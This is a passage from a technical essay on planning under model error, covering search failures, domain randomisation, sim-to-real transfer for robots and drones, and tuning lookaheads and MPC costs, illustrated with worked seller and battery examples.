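Chang and colleagues also show that a search can fail with a perfect model and perfect end values. Suppose a robot must choose the one right action out of ten at every step, and any wrong action makes a reward impossible. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of including the right one if it looks three steps ahead, but a one in ten million chance if it looks ten steps ahead. Looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest value would succeed every time.

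More accurate predictions do not always lead to better plans. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, trained four kinds of model on the same 200 recorded episodes of a robot crossing a room with fixed and moving obstacles. The same planner then used each model to compare 50 random plans ten steps ahead. Over 200 test episodes, three of the models gave statistically equivalent results, with collision rates of 12%, 14% and 18%, although the least accurate of the three had twice the squared prediction error of the most accurate. The fourth, which combined three networks, had the second-lowest error of the four but the worst results, with collisions in 38% of episodes.

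Wang counted average rewards as equivalent if they differed by less than 1, about a quarter of the typical range, so the test could miss moderate differences. The result may also depend on the setting, in which the robot couldn't see everything relevant and a collision brought a sudden, all-or-nothing penalty. Wang reports that prediction error and planning quality are correlated in fully visible problems with smooth dynamics.

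A common safeguard is to penalise plans for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In the same experiment, collisions rose from 26% to 34% as Wang increased this penalty, because the places where predictions were uncertain were often not the dangerous ones. Penalising plans that came close to obstacles, as measured by predicted sensor readings, reduced collisions to 1%.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that, of three versions of a model, the one with the best one-step accuracy worked worst for reaching distant goals. The paper suggests that the more accurate model may have led the planner to choose nearly maximal movements. But the versions also differed in how much history they used, and three versions are too few to tell the explanations apart.

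Yin and colleagues found a way to measure what share of a planner's failures come from its search. They count a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and they count all other failures as model errors. Nobody can test every possible planner, but if a better one avoids some of the failures under those conditions, then at least those failures were search errors.

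Yin and colleagues improved the planner by making the actions it tried more like those in the training data. Two of the three models read actions in blocks of five, and the actions within a block were similar in training. The standard planner drew all five independently, so they tended to cancel out, and it rarely tried a sustained push in one direction. The improved planner drew one action per block and repeated it. Over 1,188 attempts on three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance.

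A search error in this sense can still involve a flawed model. If a planner picks a plan that the model overrates, and another planner would have avoided it, the failure counts as a search error. On the two navigation tasks, at least 74% of the failures were search errors, but on the block-pushing task only 34% could be shown to be search errors using the new planner.

Pandya's experiment on the same kind of block-pushing task shows that better predictions can still help a great deal. Scoring the network's proposed plans with the true simulator raised coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator to propose plans and the network to score them gave no detectable gain.

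## How much does a tuned policy lose when its simulator is wrong?

Many tuned policies get their parameters from a simulator, and these parameters carry the simulator's errors into every decision until someone retunes them, even though the policies, unlike a planner, make no predictions when used. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, describe a common rule of thumb in reinforcement learning that methods without a model need more data but eventually perform better, because model error doesn't limit them. That applies only to methods that learn from the real system.

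### The wrong range of offers

Suppose the seller thinks that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they really run from 0 to some other limit $m$. If the seller's thresholds are $a$ for the first offer and $b$ for the second, and neither is above $m$, the average price is

$$\frac{m^2-a^2}{2m} + \frac{a}{m}\left(\frac{m^2-b^2}{2m} + \frac{b}{2}\right).$$

The best possible average is $0.695m$. The table shows what share of it each method loses.

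| Method | Thresholds | Offers to 0.7 | Offers to 1 | Offers to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic lookahead | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Exact lookahead | 0.625 and 0.5 | 8.1% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Single threshold, tuned in the simulator | 0.577 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Two-stage lookahead | 0.667 and 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Single threshold, tuned on real outcomes | $0.577m$ | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

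When offers run only to 0.7, the seller with exact lookahead refuses 89% of first offers and 71% of second offers, so 64% of sales happen at the third offer. This seller averages 0.447 instead of 0.487. The single tuned threshold does slightly worse. A rule with two thresholds would do as badly as exact lookahead, because tuning it in the wrong simulator gives the same thresholds, 5/8 and 1/2.

When offers go up to 1.3, the two-stage lookahead goes from worst to best of the four methods that assume a range of 1, and the deterministic lookahead goes from best to worst. The deterministic lookahead sells too readily, which partly offsets the seller's optimism when offers are lower than expected. The two-stage lookahead waits too readily, which helps when offers are higher than expected. So we can't tell which of these methods is most robust without knowing whether the assumed range is too high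 or too low.

A seller who learns the true range can put it into a lookahead and get the right thresholds at the next sale without any tuning, but a threshold of 0.577 stays wrong until the seller retunes it.

Since 0.577 is 1.155 times the average offer, the seller could avoid some of this loss by accepting anything above 1.155 times the forecast average, much as the baker stocks 1.15 times forecast demand. If the forecast is right, this rule loses 0.4% whether offers run to 0.7 or to 1.3. The loss still depends on where the range starts. If offers ran from 0.5 to 1, the rule would give a threshold of 0.866, when the best single threshold is 0.789, and would lose 1.5%.

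### Few parameters protect against noise

Tuning fewer parameters leaves fewer settings that can look best by luck, but it doesn't protect against a simulator whose runs are all wrong in the same direction. In the weak market, the one-parameter threshold loses more than the two-parameter rule would.

The number of parameters is also a crude guide to how badly a policy may overfit noise in its tuning data. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* compares two ordering rules over $T$ periods. One has $T$ parameters, an order-up-to level for each period. The other has two, a trigger level and a fill-up level. The paper bounds the gap between performance on the tuning data and performance on new demand. This bound doesn't grow with $T$ for the first rule but grows with the logarithm of $T$ for the second, probably because a tiny change in the trigger level can move an order to a different period and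 so change the stock in many later periods.

### Tuning in many simulators at once

The usual remedy for a doubtful simulator is domain randomisation, which means tuning a policy across many versions of the simulator. Let $\xi$ stand for the quantities that the designer is unsure of, such as a robot's mass, its friction or the delay in its motors. The designer chooses a distribution for $\xi$ and solves

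$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ \mathbb{E}\left\{\sum_{t=0}^{T} C\big(S_t, X(S_t\mid\theta)\big)\ \Big|\ \xi\right\}\right].$$

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes the outer average as the key difference from the ordinary problem and notes that the idea predates its popularity in deep learning.

The seller can simulate ranges of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 equally often. When offers go up to $m$, a single threshold $t$ no higher than $m$ gives an average price of $(m + t - t^3/m^2)/2$. The threshold that maximises the mean of this price over the three ranges is 0.525. A more cautious seller might instead maximise the average price in the worst of the three ranges. Whatever the threshold, the worst range is 0.7, so this seller tunes for that range alone and uses 0.404.

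| How the seller tunes | Threshold | Offers to 0.7 | Offers to 1 | Offers to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a range of 1 only | 0.577 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| On all three ranges, for the average | 0.525 | 4.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| For the worst range | 0.404 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 7.9% |

Randomising halves the largest loss but loses a little in the market the seller originally expected. It raises the average price over the three markets by only 0.4%, so its main benefit here is protection against large losses. Tuning for the worst case gives up much more. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, conclude that this kind of caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but lowers performance otherwise.

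Randomising the simulator helps much more when a wrong model can make a system unstable. Take the earlier linear-quadratic example, in which the state doubles each period without control. A designer who models the growth factor as 1.5 gets the rule $x = -1.087S$, whose cost is about three times the minimum. Tuning the rule across simulators with growth factors of 1, 1.5 and 2 instead gives about $x = -1.335S$, whose cost is only 18% above the minimum. If the true factor were 1.5, however, randomising would raise the cost by 9%. If it were 1, the randomised rule's cost would be 94% above the minimum, compared with 36% for the original rule.

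*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in general. A designer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its matrices, and calculates a region that probably contains the true values. Certainty equivalence ignores this region, robust control minimises the largest possible excess cost within it, and domain randomisation minimises the average cost over it.

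With all three methods, the excess cost eventually falls in proportion to $1/N$. Certainty equivalence and randomisation achieve the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Robust control has a worse bound, and the experiments suggest that it also performs worse. With little data, however, robust control can stabilise a system that certainty equivalence would leave unstable. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that randomisation falls between the two. Their experiments support this, but their proof for randomisation requires more data than the existing one for certainty equivalence.

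The result for randomisation depends on narrowing the range as data accumulate. If the range's width is fixed, the bound on the excess cost includes a term that never shrinks.

### The trade-off on real drones

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the same trade-off in flight. They estimated the physical parameters of two racing drones from manual flights, then trained neural networks in simulation to fly each drone around a figure-eight track with seven gates. During training they multiplied each parameter by a random factor within 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of 1. They also trained one network on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each network flew three times for 12 seconds, and they repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The average rewards for the larger drone were:

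| Randomisation in training | Reward in simulation | Reward in real flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 77.5 | 61.1 |

The network trained without randomisation performed best in simulation but stopped passing through the gates in reality. Randomising by 10% lowered the simulated reward by 4% but raised the real reward more than fivefold. Further randomisation slowed the drone without increasing the reward. The smaller drone showed the same pattern, with real rewards of 8 without randomisation and 60 with 10%.

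With three flights per network, the difference between the 10% and 20% networks is too small to mean much, and the 20% network actually passed slightly more gates. The drop in performance without randomisation is far too large to be due to chance.

Designers still choose randomisation ranges largely by trial and error, according to He and Xu. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), varying thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%, with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds, was enough for drones to fly in reality without retraining. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough, so its designers had to improve the simulated motors first and then randomised only what they were still unsure of.

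### Measuring how far a policy has over-fitted

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to measure over-fitting to a simulator. Suppose a designer draws $n$ simulators at random and tunes a policy on them. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the policy's average reward in these $n$ simulators, and $J(\theta)$ its average over all the simulators that the designer could have drawn. The simulation optimisation bias is

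$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

On average, a tuned policy scores at least as well on the simulators used to tune it as on new ones drawn the same way, because tuning also fits the peculiarities of the particular simulators drawn. A planner's chosen plan looks too good in the same way, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the seller draws one of the three ranges at random and tunes a single threshold for it. Over many such draws, the tuned threshold appears to earn 0.6925 on average. The best single threshold for all three ranges earns 0.6749, so the bias is 0.0176. When the thresholds tuned on one range are used across all three, they earn 0.6574 on average, which is 0.0175 less than the best threshold. Muratore and colleagues call this shortfall the optimality gap. They prove that tuning on more simulators reduces the bias or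 leaves it unchanged.

Nobody can calculate the gap exactly for a robot, because that would require finding the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues estimate it instead.

1. Tune a candidate policy on $n$ random simulators.
2. Draw several fresh sets of simulators, and tune a reference policy on each set, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the references in the fresh simulators with the same random numbers. The references' average lead is the estimated gap.
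4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. If it exceeds a chosen tolerance, increase the number of simulators and start again.

The references have an advantage because they are evaluated in the same simulators they were tuned on. If the tuning finds good references, this makes the estimate too high on average, and so the stopping rule is cautious.

Muratore and colleagues tested policies tuned in simulation on two real machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies tuned on a single standard simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of the 40 trials with the ball and all ten with the pole. Policies tuned on randomised simulators succeeded in most cases. All the policies did worse on the real pole than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to effects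 missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear.

The gear also shows the limit of the method. The estimated gap is informative only if the real system resembles a simulator the designer might have sampled, and nobody can guarantee that it does.

### Errors that randomising doesn't cover

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real systems the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists closing it among the field's most pressing challenges. The gap can be very large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a program trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on a normalised scale when it controlled the real system.

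A powerful tuning method tends to find errors in the simulator that raise the policy's score. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that has to place a can beside a pot. When the can is on the left, the robot should use its left arm. Some policies reached across with the right arm instead and struck the pot on the way. The simulated pot slid far enough to end up near the can, which the simulator counted as a success. The real pot moved much less, so the same motion often failed on the real robot.

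Simple rules may also transfer better because they have less room to exploit an error like this. Tuning the baker's order-up-to level could make that one number badly wrong, but it couldn't create a new kind of behaviour the way tuning a neural network that controls a robot's joints can.

In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) restrict a complex policy in a different way. They first train a neural network to imitate a real robot's recorded actions. The network turns an observation and some random numbers into an action. They then freeze the network and use simulation to tune only a small program that chooses those numbers, so the robot keeps to actions the original network could have produced. Their best version also allows small corrections.

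Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand. The average success rate on the real robot rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best alternative method reached 59.5%. Because of the restriction, tuning can't discover a good action that is far from anything the imitating network would do.

A simulator that overestimates performance can still be useful for tuning, as long as it ranks the settings correctly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every robot policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In paired trials, the simulated robot succeeded where the real one failed 57 times, and the reverse happened 10 times. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. Comparisons between policies still carried over to the real robot.

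*Physical AI* (2026) describes a measure that penalises a simulator for ranking two policies in the wrong order, in proportion to the difference between their real success rates. The seller's simulator would do badly on this measure in the weak market, where it ranks a threshold of 0.577 above one of 0.404, although their real averages are 0.442 and 0.485 respectively.

### What it costs to learn from real outcomes

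Tuning on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, and the threshold tuned this way loses only 0.4% in every market. But this tuning can take a lot of data. When offers go up to 0.7, the seller needs about 160 real sales with each of the thresholds 0.404 and 0.577 before the difference in price is twice its standard error.

Estimating the range takes far less data. If the seller takes the highest of the first 20 offers as the limit and uses exact lookahead, the average loss is only about 0.2%. Every offer, even a refused one, gives information about the range, whereas a completed sale gives only one noisy price for one threshold.

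Tu and Recht proved that a similar difference exists in some linear-quadratic problems. The state has $n$ numbers, the decision has $d$, and the learner observes $N$ runs of $T$ periods each. One learner estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ from the runs and applies certainty equivalence. Another uses the policy gradient, multiplying the derivative for each decision by the costs that follow it.

To reduce noise, people usually subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of what the costs would have been anyway. Tu and Recht studied three versions, and these are the rates at which the excess cost shrinks, leaving out constant factors:

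| Method | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most $nd/N$ |
| Policy gradient with almost no baseline | at least $T^2 d n^3/N$ |
| Policy gradient, subtracting the value of the state | at least $T d n^2/N$ |
| Policy gradient, using the exact advantage of each decision | at least $d^2 n/N$ |

The advantage of a decision is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average decision in that state. With $n = 10$, $d = 3$ and $T = 50$, the policy gradient with almost no baseline needs about 250,000 times as many runs as the fitted model. The second version needs 500 times as many, and the third needs three times as many. The true ratios also depend on the constants. The comparison favors the policy gradient, because the learner is given the exact baselines, which would normally require the model to calculate. Tu and Recht also show that no method can improve on $nd/N$ for these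 problems by more than a constant factor.

The result holds only when $N$ is large and for a narrow family of problems, in which control is not penalized and the best decision cancels all of the predictable part of the next state. More importantly, it requires the fitted model to have the correct form. Suppose nine offers in ten are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the tenth is exactly 1. A seller who assumes that offers are spread evenly from 0 to the highest one seen will conclude that the limit is 1. More data will not correct this, so the seller keeps losing 6.3% of the attainable average. The best single threshold, which the seller could find from real sales, loses 0.7%.

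Robots wear out and break during trials, so learning entirely from real outcomes is often impractical. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that a main limitation of methods without a model is that they need many interactions. A common compromise is to do most of the learning in simulation and finish on the real system. He and Xu describe a grasping policy that learned in simulation and succeeded in 70% of real attempts before any real practice. After 5,000 real grasps it succeeded in 91%, comparable to a policy that had learned from 580,000.

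## Can tuning repair a lookahead whose model is wrong?

A policy can learn in simulation and then finish learning on the real system, using real experience to correct what it learned from the simulator. One can do something similar with a lookahead by keeping its crude model and tuning a few numbers inside it.

The seller who plans with the average offer accepts too readily because the plan leaves out the option to refuse a poor second offer. Suppose the seller multiplies the forecast of 0.5 by a number $\theta$ before planning, so that the plan accepts any offer above $\theta/2$. Tuning gives $\theta \approx 1.155$, which restores the tuned threshold of 0.577 and raises the average price from 0.6875 to 0.6925. The inflated forecast is a worse prediction, since offers still average 0.5, but it leads to better decisions because the extra 15% roughly makes up for the missing option.

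### Tuning the inside of a lookahead

Powell and Ghadimi call a lookahead with tuned parameters a parametric cost function approximation, and they class it as a hybrid of a direct lookahead approximation (DLA) and a cost function approximation (CFA).

1. Write down the deterministic lookahead that one would use if the forecasts were certain.
2. Insert parameters where uncertainty ought to change the plan, such as a multiplier on each forecast.
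3. Simulate the whole policy, solving the lookahead in every simulated period, in a base model that contains what the lookahead leaves out.
4. Search for the parameters with the best average total, as for any other policy.
5. In the field, solve the same lookahead with the tuned parameters in it.

The tuned lookahead takes no longer to solve than the plain one, so the extra computing all comes beforehand.

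The seller can do better still with one multiplier, $\theta_1$, for the next offer and another, $\theta_2$, for the offer after that. At the first offer, the seller predicts that the next two offers will be $\theta_1/2$ and $\theta_2/2$ and compares the offer in hand with the larger. The seller compares the second offer with $\theta_1/2$ alone. Tuning gives $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 1.25$, so the thresholds are 5/8 and 1/2, the same as the best policy's, even though the lookahead still contains no randomness.

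Parameters can also be placed outside the forecasts. Ghadimi, Perkins and Powell (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning via Parametric Cost Function Approximation for Multistage Stochastic Programming*, suggest that a battery's plan should keep a minimum amount of energy in store, in case the wind drops, and some empty space, in case it picks up. They point out that a stochastic lookahead with few scenarios keeps a reserve only when one of those scenarios needs it, while a tuned minimum applies all day. The policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal unless the parameters can produce the best policy.

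### What the simulator has to contain

The battery operator from the earlier example can also use a multiplier. Power costs \$40 per megawatt-hour at six, \$50 at ten and \$100 at midnight. With a deterministic lookahead, the operator plans for the average shortfall and buys 5 megawatt-hours at six. The ten o'clock forecast is equally likely to show a shortfall of 10 megawatt-hours or none. If it shows a shortfall, the operator buys 5 more, so the average cost is \$325.

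Suppose the operator multiplies any forecast made six hours ahead by $\theta$. For $\theta$ between 0 and 2, the average cost is $250 + 75\theta$ dollars. Tuning therefore moves $\theta$ to 0, so the operator waits until ten and pays an average of \$250, the lowest possible.

Tuning works only if the simulator updates the forecast at ten. If the simulator keeps the six o'clock forecast until midnight, waiting looks expensive, and tuning moves $\theta$ to 2. The operator then buys all 10 megawatt-hours at six and pays \$400, which is worse than not tuning. A multiplier can also go out of date. If the ten o'clock updates stopped arriving, the multiplier of 0 would cost \$500 on average, compared with \$450 for the untuned lookahead.

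Tuning corrects only the errors that show up in the tuning runs. Suppose the seller forecasts an average offer of 0.5, but offers actually range from 0 to 0.7. Tuning on real sales would eventually move the two multipliers to 0.7 and 0.875, and the seller would again have the best policy. Tuning in a simulator where offers range up to 1 would leave the multipliers unchanged, and the seller would still lose 8.1%.

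### The experiment with rolling wind forecasts

Ghadimi and Powell tested the idea on a problem they think researchers neglect, in which wind forecasts keep changing. In their simulation, a manager meets a known demand with wind power, stored energy and grid power at known prices, so only the wind is uncertain. The manager plans with a deterministic lookahead that covers the next 23 periods and limits planned wind use to the forecast. Ghadimi and Powell multiplied the forecasts in this limit by tuned parameters. With a multiplier below 1, the manager counts on less wind and keeps more energy in storage.

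They averaged each policy's result over 1,000 simulated paths. With a single multiplier for all forecasts, they tried five levels of forecast noise, including none. The best multiplier was 1 when the forecasts were perfect and a different value when they were noisy. They also tried a separate multiplier for each of the 23 periods, with perfect forecasts. Varying one at a time, they found that each did best at 1. This suggests that the multipliers were correcting for uncertainty and not for some other fault in the lookahead.

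At one noise level, a single tuned multiplier gained about \$5,000 over the untuned lookahead, and 23 multipliers gained at least \$40,000, probably because a single multiplier treats the fairly reliable forecast for the next period the same way as one for much later. Searching over 23 parameters is harder, but the multipliers depend only on how far ahead the forecast looks, not on the time of day, which keeps their number down. Ghadimi and Powell also propose a two-parameter compromise, $\theta_1 e^{\theta_2 \tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of periods ahead.

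In a companion experiment, Powell and Ghadimi put multipliers on forecasts of both wind and demand, and started the search from a range of values. Most searches ended with a policy 20% to 50% better than the untuned lookahead. The results varied with the starting point because the average reward has several peaks.

Both experiments compare the tuned lookahead only with the same lookahead untuned, so they show that tuning helps a deterministic lookahead, but not that the tuned version beats a stochastic lookahead or a value function. Powell and Ghadimi argue that neither alternative can represent changing forecasts well in this problem. That is plausible, because a forecast adds many numbers to the state, but they didn't test it. Ghadimi and Powell also generated the test forecasts with the model they used for tuning, so their results don't show how much of the gain would be lost if the simulator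 were wrong.

### Correcting the costs instead of the model

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that tuning the costs a lookahead minimises can, in principle, let it make the best possible decisions in the real system even if its model is wrong.

Let $V(s)$ and $Q(s,x)$ be the optimal values and Q-factors of the real system, measured as costs, so that lower is better. The lookahead's model predicts a next state $\hat s'$, which may be quite wrong. Gros and Zanon replace the cost of each period with

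$$\hat C(s,x) = Q(s,x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat s') \mid s,x\big],$$

and they add $V$ as the cost of the state in which the plan ends. The first decision of the plan is then optimal in the real system, for any horizon. This is true even if the real system is random and the model is deterministic.

The proof starts with a plan of one period. Its total cost is $\hat C(s,x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s')]$, which equals $Q(s,x)$ because the model's prediction cancels. Each further period adds the discounted value of $Q(s,x) - V(s)$ at some predicted state. This difference is the extra cost of not taking the best decision in that state, so it is zero for the best decision and never negative. The optimal policy therefore minimises every term at once, whatever states the model predicts.

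We can check this on the linear-quadratic example in which the state doubles each period without control. With a modelled growth factor of 1.4, the lookahead's rule was too weak to stop the growth, and the total cost was infinite. The true value function is $V(S) = 4.236S^2$, so the new cost is

$$\hat C(S,x) \approx 9.64S^2 + 5.08Sx + x^2.$$

With this cost and the end value $4.236S^2$, planning with the wrong factor of 1.4 still gives $x = -1.618S$, the best rule for the real system. The term $5.08Sx$ is negative when the control pushes against the state, so it rewards the extra effort that would be unnecessary if the factor were 1.4.

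The theorem has two important conditions. One is that $V$ must stay finite along the path that the model predicts under the optimal policy. Forbidden states have infinite cost, so this condition can fail when the model is badly wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot's best movement would take it over a ledge, the planner will reject that movement, and no tuning of this kind can change that.

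The other condition is that the lookahead has enough adjustable parameters to represent $\hat C$ and $V$. Gros and Zanon admit that suitable parameters don't exist in most non-trivial practical cases. Calculating $\hat C$ directly doesn't help, because it requires $Q$, and anyone who had $Q$ could choose the decision with the lowest value without a lookahead.

Suppose that only the weight on $S^2$ can be tuned in the example. Raising it makes the rule stronger, but with a modelled factor of 1.4 the rule never gets beyond $x = -1.4S$, so the cost stays at least about 9% above the minimum. Tuning this one number removes an infinite loss, but removing the remaining 9% would require the term in $Sx$, which somebody has to think of including.

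One can also keep the original costs and ask which models would give the best decisions. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) and *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) give necessary and sufficient conditions for a model to do so. For a deterministic model, it is enough that the value of the predicted state equals the average value of the states that really follow, up to a constant. A second offer of $w$ is worth $\max(w, \tfrac12)$ to the seller, which averages 5/8, so the ideal forecast of the second offer is 5/8. Fitting the forecast to past offers as accurately as possible gives their average, 1/2, and leads to worse decisions.

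### Tuning a controller on data

Since nobody can write down the ideal costs, Gros and Zanon choose a limited set of parameters and tune them with reinforcement learning. The plan's total cost serves as an estimate of $Q$. After each real decision, Q-learning adjusts the parameters, using the total cost of the next plan as the value of the next state. Q-learning may not find the best available parameters. A good estimate of $Q$ also doesn't guarantee a good policy, so they also describe a policy gradient method, which lowers the policy's cost directly. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also uses a parametrised controller to approximate $Q$.

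A neural network could also learn $Q$ without any planning. But according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, a planner can guarantee that the system stays within its limits, as far as its model is right, while reinforcement learning struggles with safety. Tuning weakens this advantage a little. Gros and Zanon have to replace infinite penalties for breaking a limit with large finite ones, because learning from infinite penalties is impossible. When a violation would be dangerous, they suggest planning for several possible models at once.

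Learning from real decisions can take many trials. In *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) try to reduce the number with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical estimate of performance to the trials so far and uses it to choose which parameters to try next. Their version learns from both the measured cost and an estimate of its slope, and they demonstrate it on a numerical example.

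*Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2026) tunes the controller while also learning the model. After each run, the method updates the model from the observed states, calculates how the cost of that run would have changed with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step. The tests used randomly generated linear systems with four state variables, limited controls and random disturbances. The controller looked five steps ahead and began with a model that was 30% wrong.

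They compared each controller with one that knew the true system and every future disturbance. These are the average extra costs:

| Controller | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Wrong model, original costs | 815% |
| Learned model, original costs, standard end value | about 195% |
| Costs tuned, planner's model also tuned | 30% |
| Costs tuned, planner uses the latest learned model | 11% |

Even the best possible controller would have some extra cost, because no real controller can foresee disturbances. Learning the model and using a standard end value removed most of the original loss, and tuning the costs removed most of the rest. The version that could also tune the planner's model did worse, even though it had more freedom.

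The true systems and the model were both linear, so the learned model could become almost exact. Zuliani and colleagues prove that the parameters then converge to a point where no small change helps, provided that the runs provide enough information about the system. If they don't, the guarantee is weaker. One can sample many models that fit the data and calculate the slope of the cost under each, which gives a probable upper limit on how far the tuned parameters are from such a point. If the limit is high, more tuning may still help a lot.

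### A short lookahead with a value at the end

Gros and Zanon's lookahead ends with a value function, the other common way of combining the classes. The value function corrects the battery plan that sells everything by midnight. If stored energy will save \$60 per megawatt-hour in the morning, a plan that stops at midnight and values each remaining megawatt-hour at \$60 won't sell it for \$40 at 11 p.m.

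A value at the end of a short lookahead can replace a very long horizon. With a hundred offers still to come, the seller who looked only one offer ahead had a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.98. Using the earlier approximation $1 - 2/n$ as a rough end value, where $n$ is the number of offers to come, raises the threshold to 0.98. Without an end value, the seller would have to look more than ninety offers ahead to get as close to the right threshold.

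Powell notes that the lookahead also makes the value function easier to build. A value function for six in the evening has to account for the whole night's wind forecast, which made value functions so difficult for the battery. If a lookahead covers the hours until midnight, the value function only has to describe what energy is worth from midnight on. Forecasts for that period are vaguer, so the value function might need only the amount stored and perhaps the total expected wind.

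Bertsekas explains why the combination works. Looking several periods ahead is the same as looking one period ahead with a better end value, which the remaining periods of the plan calculate when the decision is made. In the one-number linear-quadratic problem with a true growth factor of 1, the right end value is $1.618S^2$ and the best decision is $-0.618S$. If the end value is instead set to $3S^2$, almost twice as high, looking one period ahead gives $-0.75S$, two periods gives $-0.636S$ and three gives $-0.621S$. When the model is wrong, a good end value also lets the plan rely on the model for fewer periods.

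### Do four classes cover everything?

These hybrids are a good test of Powell's claim that his four classes cover every method. A PFA, a CFA and a deterministic lookahead with a tuned multiplier have already all produced the seller's threshold of 0.577.

The threshold can also come from a value function. Suppose the seller keeps a single estimate of what the item is worth after a refusal, however many offers remain. The seller accepts any offer above the estimate, and after each refusal moves the estimate towards the price the item eventually fetches. The estimate settles at $1/\sqrt3$, which is again about 0.577.

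Powell would class this policy as a value function approximation (VFA), because its number estimates value, but he would class the same formula with a tuned number as a cost function approximation (CFA). Estimating and tuning give the same number here, but in general they don't. If the first offer is always between 0.5 and 1, and the others are as before, the estimate still settles at 0.577, but the best tuned value is 0.608. Tuning raises the average price slightly, from 0.7629 to 0.7641. This fits Powell's advice to estimate the weights first and tune from there.

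The distinction is therefore real, though the formula doesn't show it. It matters mostly for how else the number can be used. The estimate of 0.577 is what an unsold item will fetch on average after a refusal, which could help a dealer decide what to pay for one. The tuned value of 0.608 is useful only for deciding whether to accept an offer.

The claim that the classes are universal is hard to deny once you allow hybrids. Powell counts any policy without an optimisation problem inside it as a PFA. Every other policy optimises something that can include tuned adjustments, estimated values, an explicit model of later periods, or a mixture of these. One of his examples, an optimisation with a penalty for straying from a simple rule, mixes a PFA with another class. The claim is therefore more like a definition than a discovery, and it doesn't predict which policy will do well. It is useful in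 practice as a checklist, and Powell says he wants people to consider all four classes before choosing one.

Other researchers divide the same methods differently. Bertsekas treats direct lookahead and value functions as two ways to approximate future cost, with lookahead calculating it on the spot and value functions beforehand. Reiter and colleagues group methods that combine planning with reinforcement learning by the planner's role. The planner may be part of the policy, calculate the value of a state, or act as an expert whose decisions a neural network learns to copy.

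The copying network does not fit neatly into Powell's scheme. It contains no optimisation problem, so it is a PFA, which places it in the policy-search family. But its parameters come from imitating a lookahead, which ties it to the lookahead family, and nobody has tuned them by how well the network performs over time. The network needs the planner's model only during training, and any mistakes it copied from the planner stay in its parameters until someone retrains it.

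## Which approach did better when both were tried on the same problem?

Powell thinks it unlikely that anyone would test all four classes of policy on one problem, though he names one notable exception. Most direct comparisons cover two or three methods, and many concern batteries, because researchers can shrink a battery problem enough to solve it exactly while keeping prices and wind uncertain.

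Some of these studies report a policy's profit as a percentage of the best possible policy's profit, and others as a percentage of what someone who knew the whole future would earn. The seller's tuned threshold averages 0.6925, which is 99.6% of the best policy's average but only 92% of the 0.75 that perfect foresight would earn. The best policy itself gets only 93% on the second scale. A score of 90% therefore means that a policy is missing a tenth of the attainable profit on the first scale, but on the second it may be nearly as good as the best policy.

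### One battery, five versions

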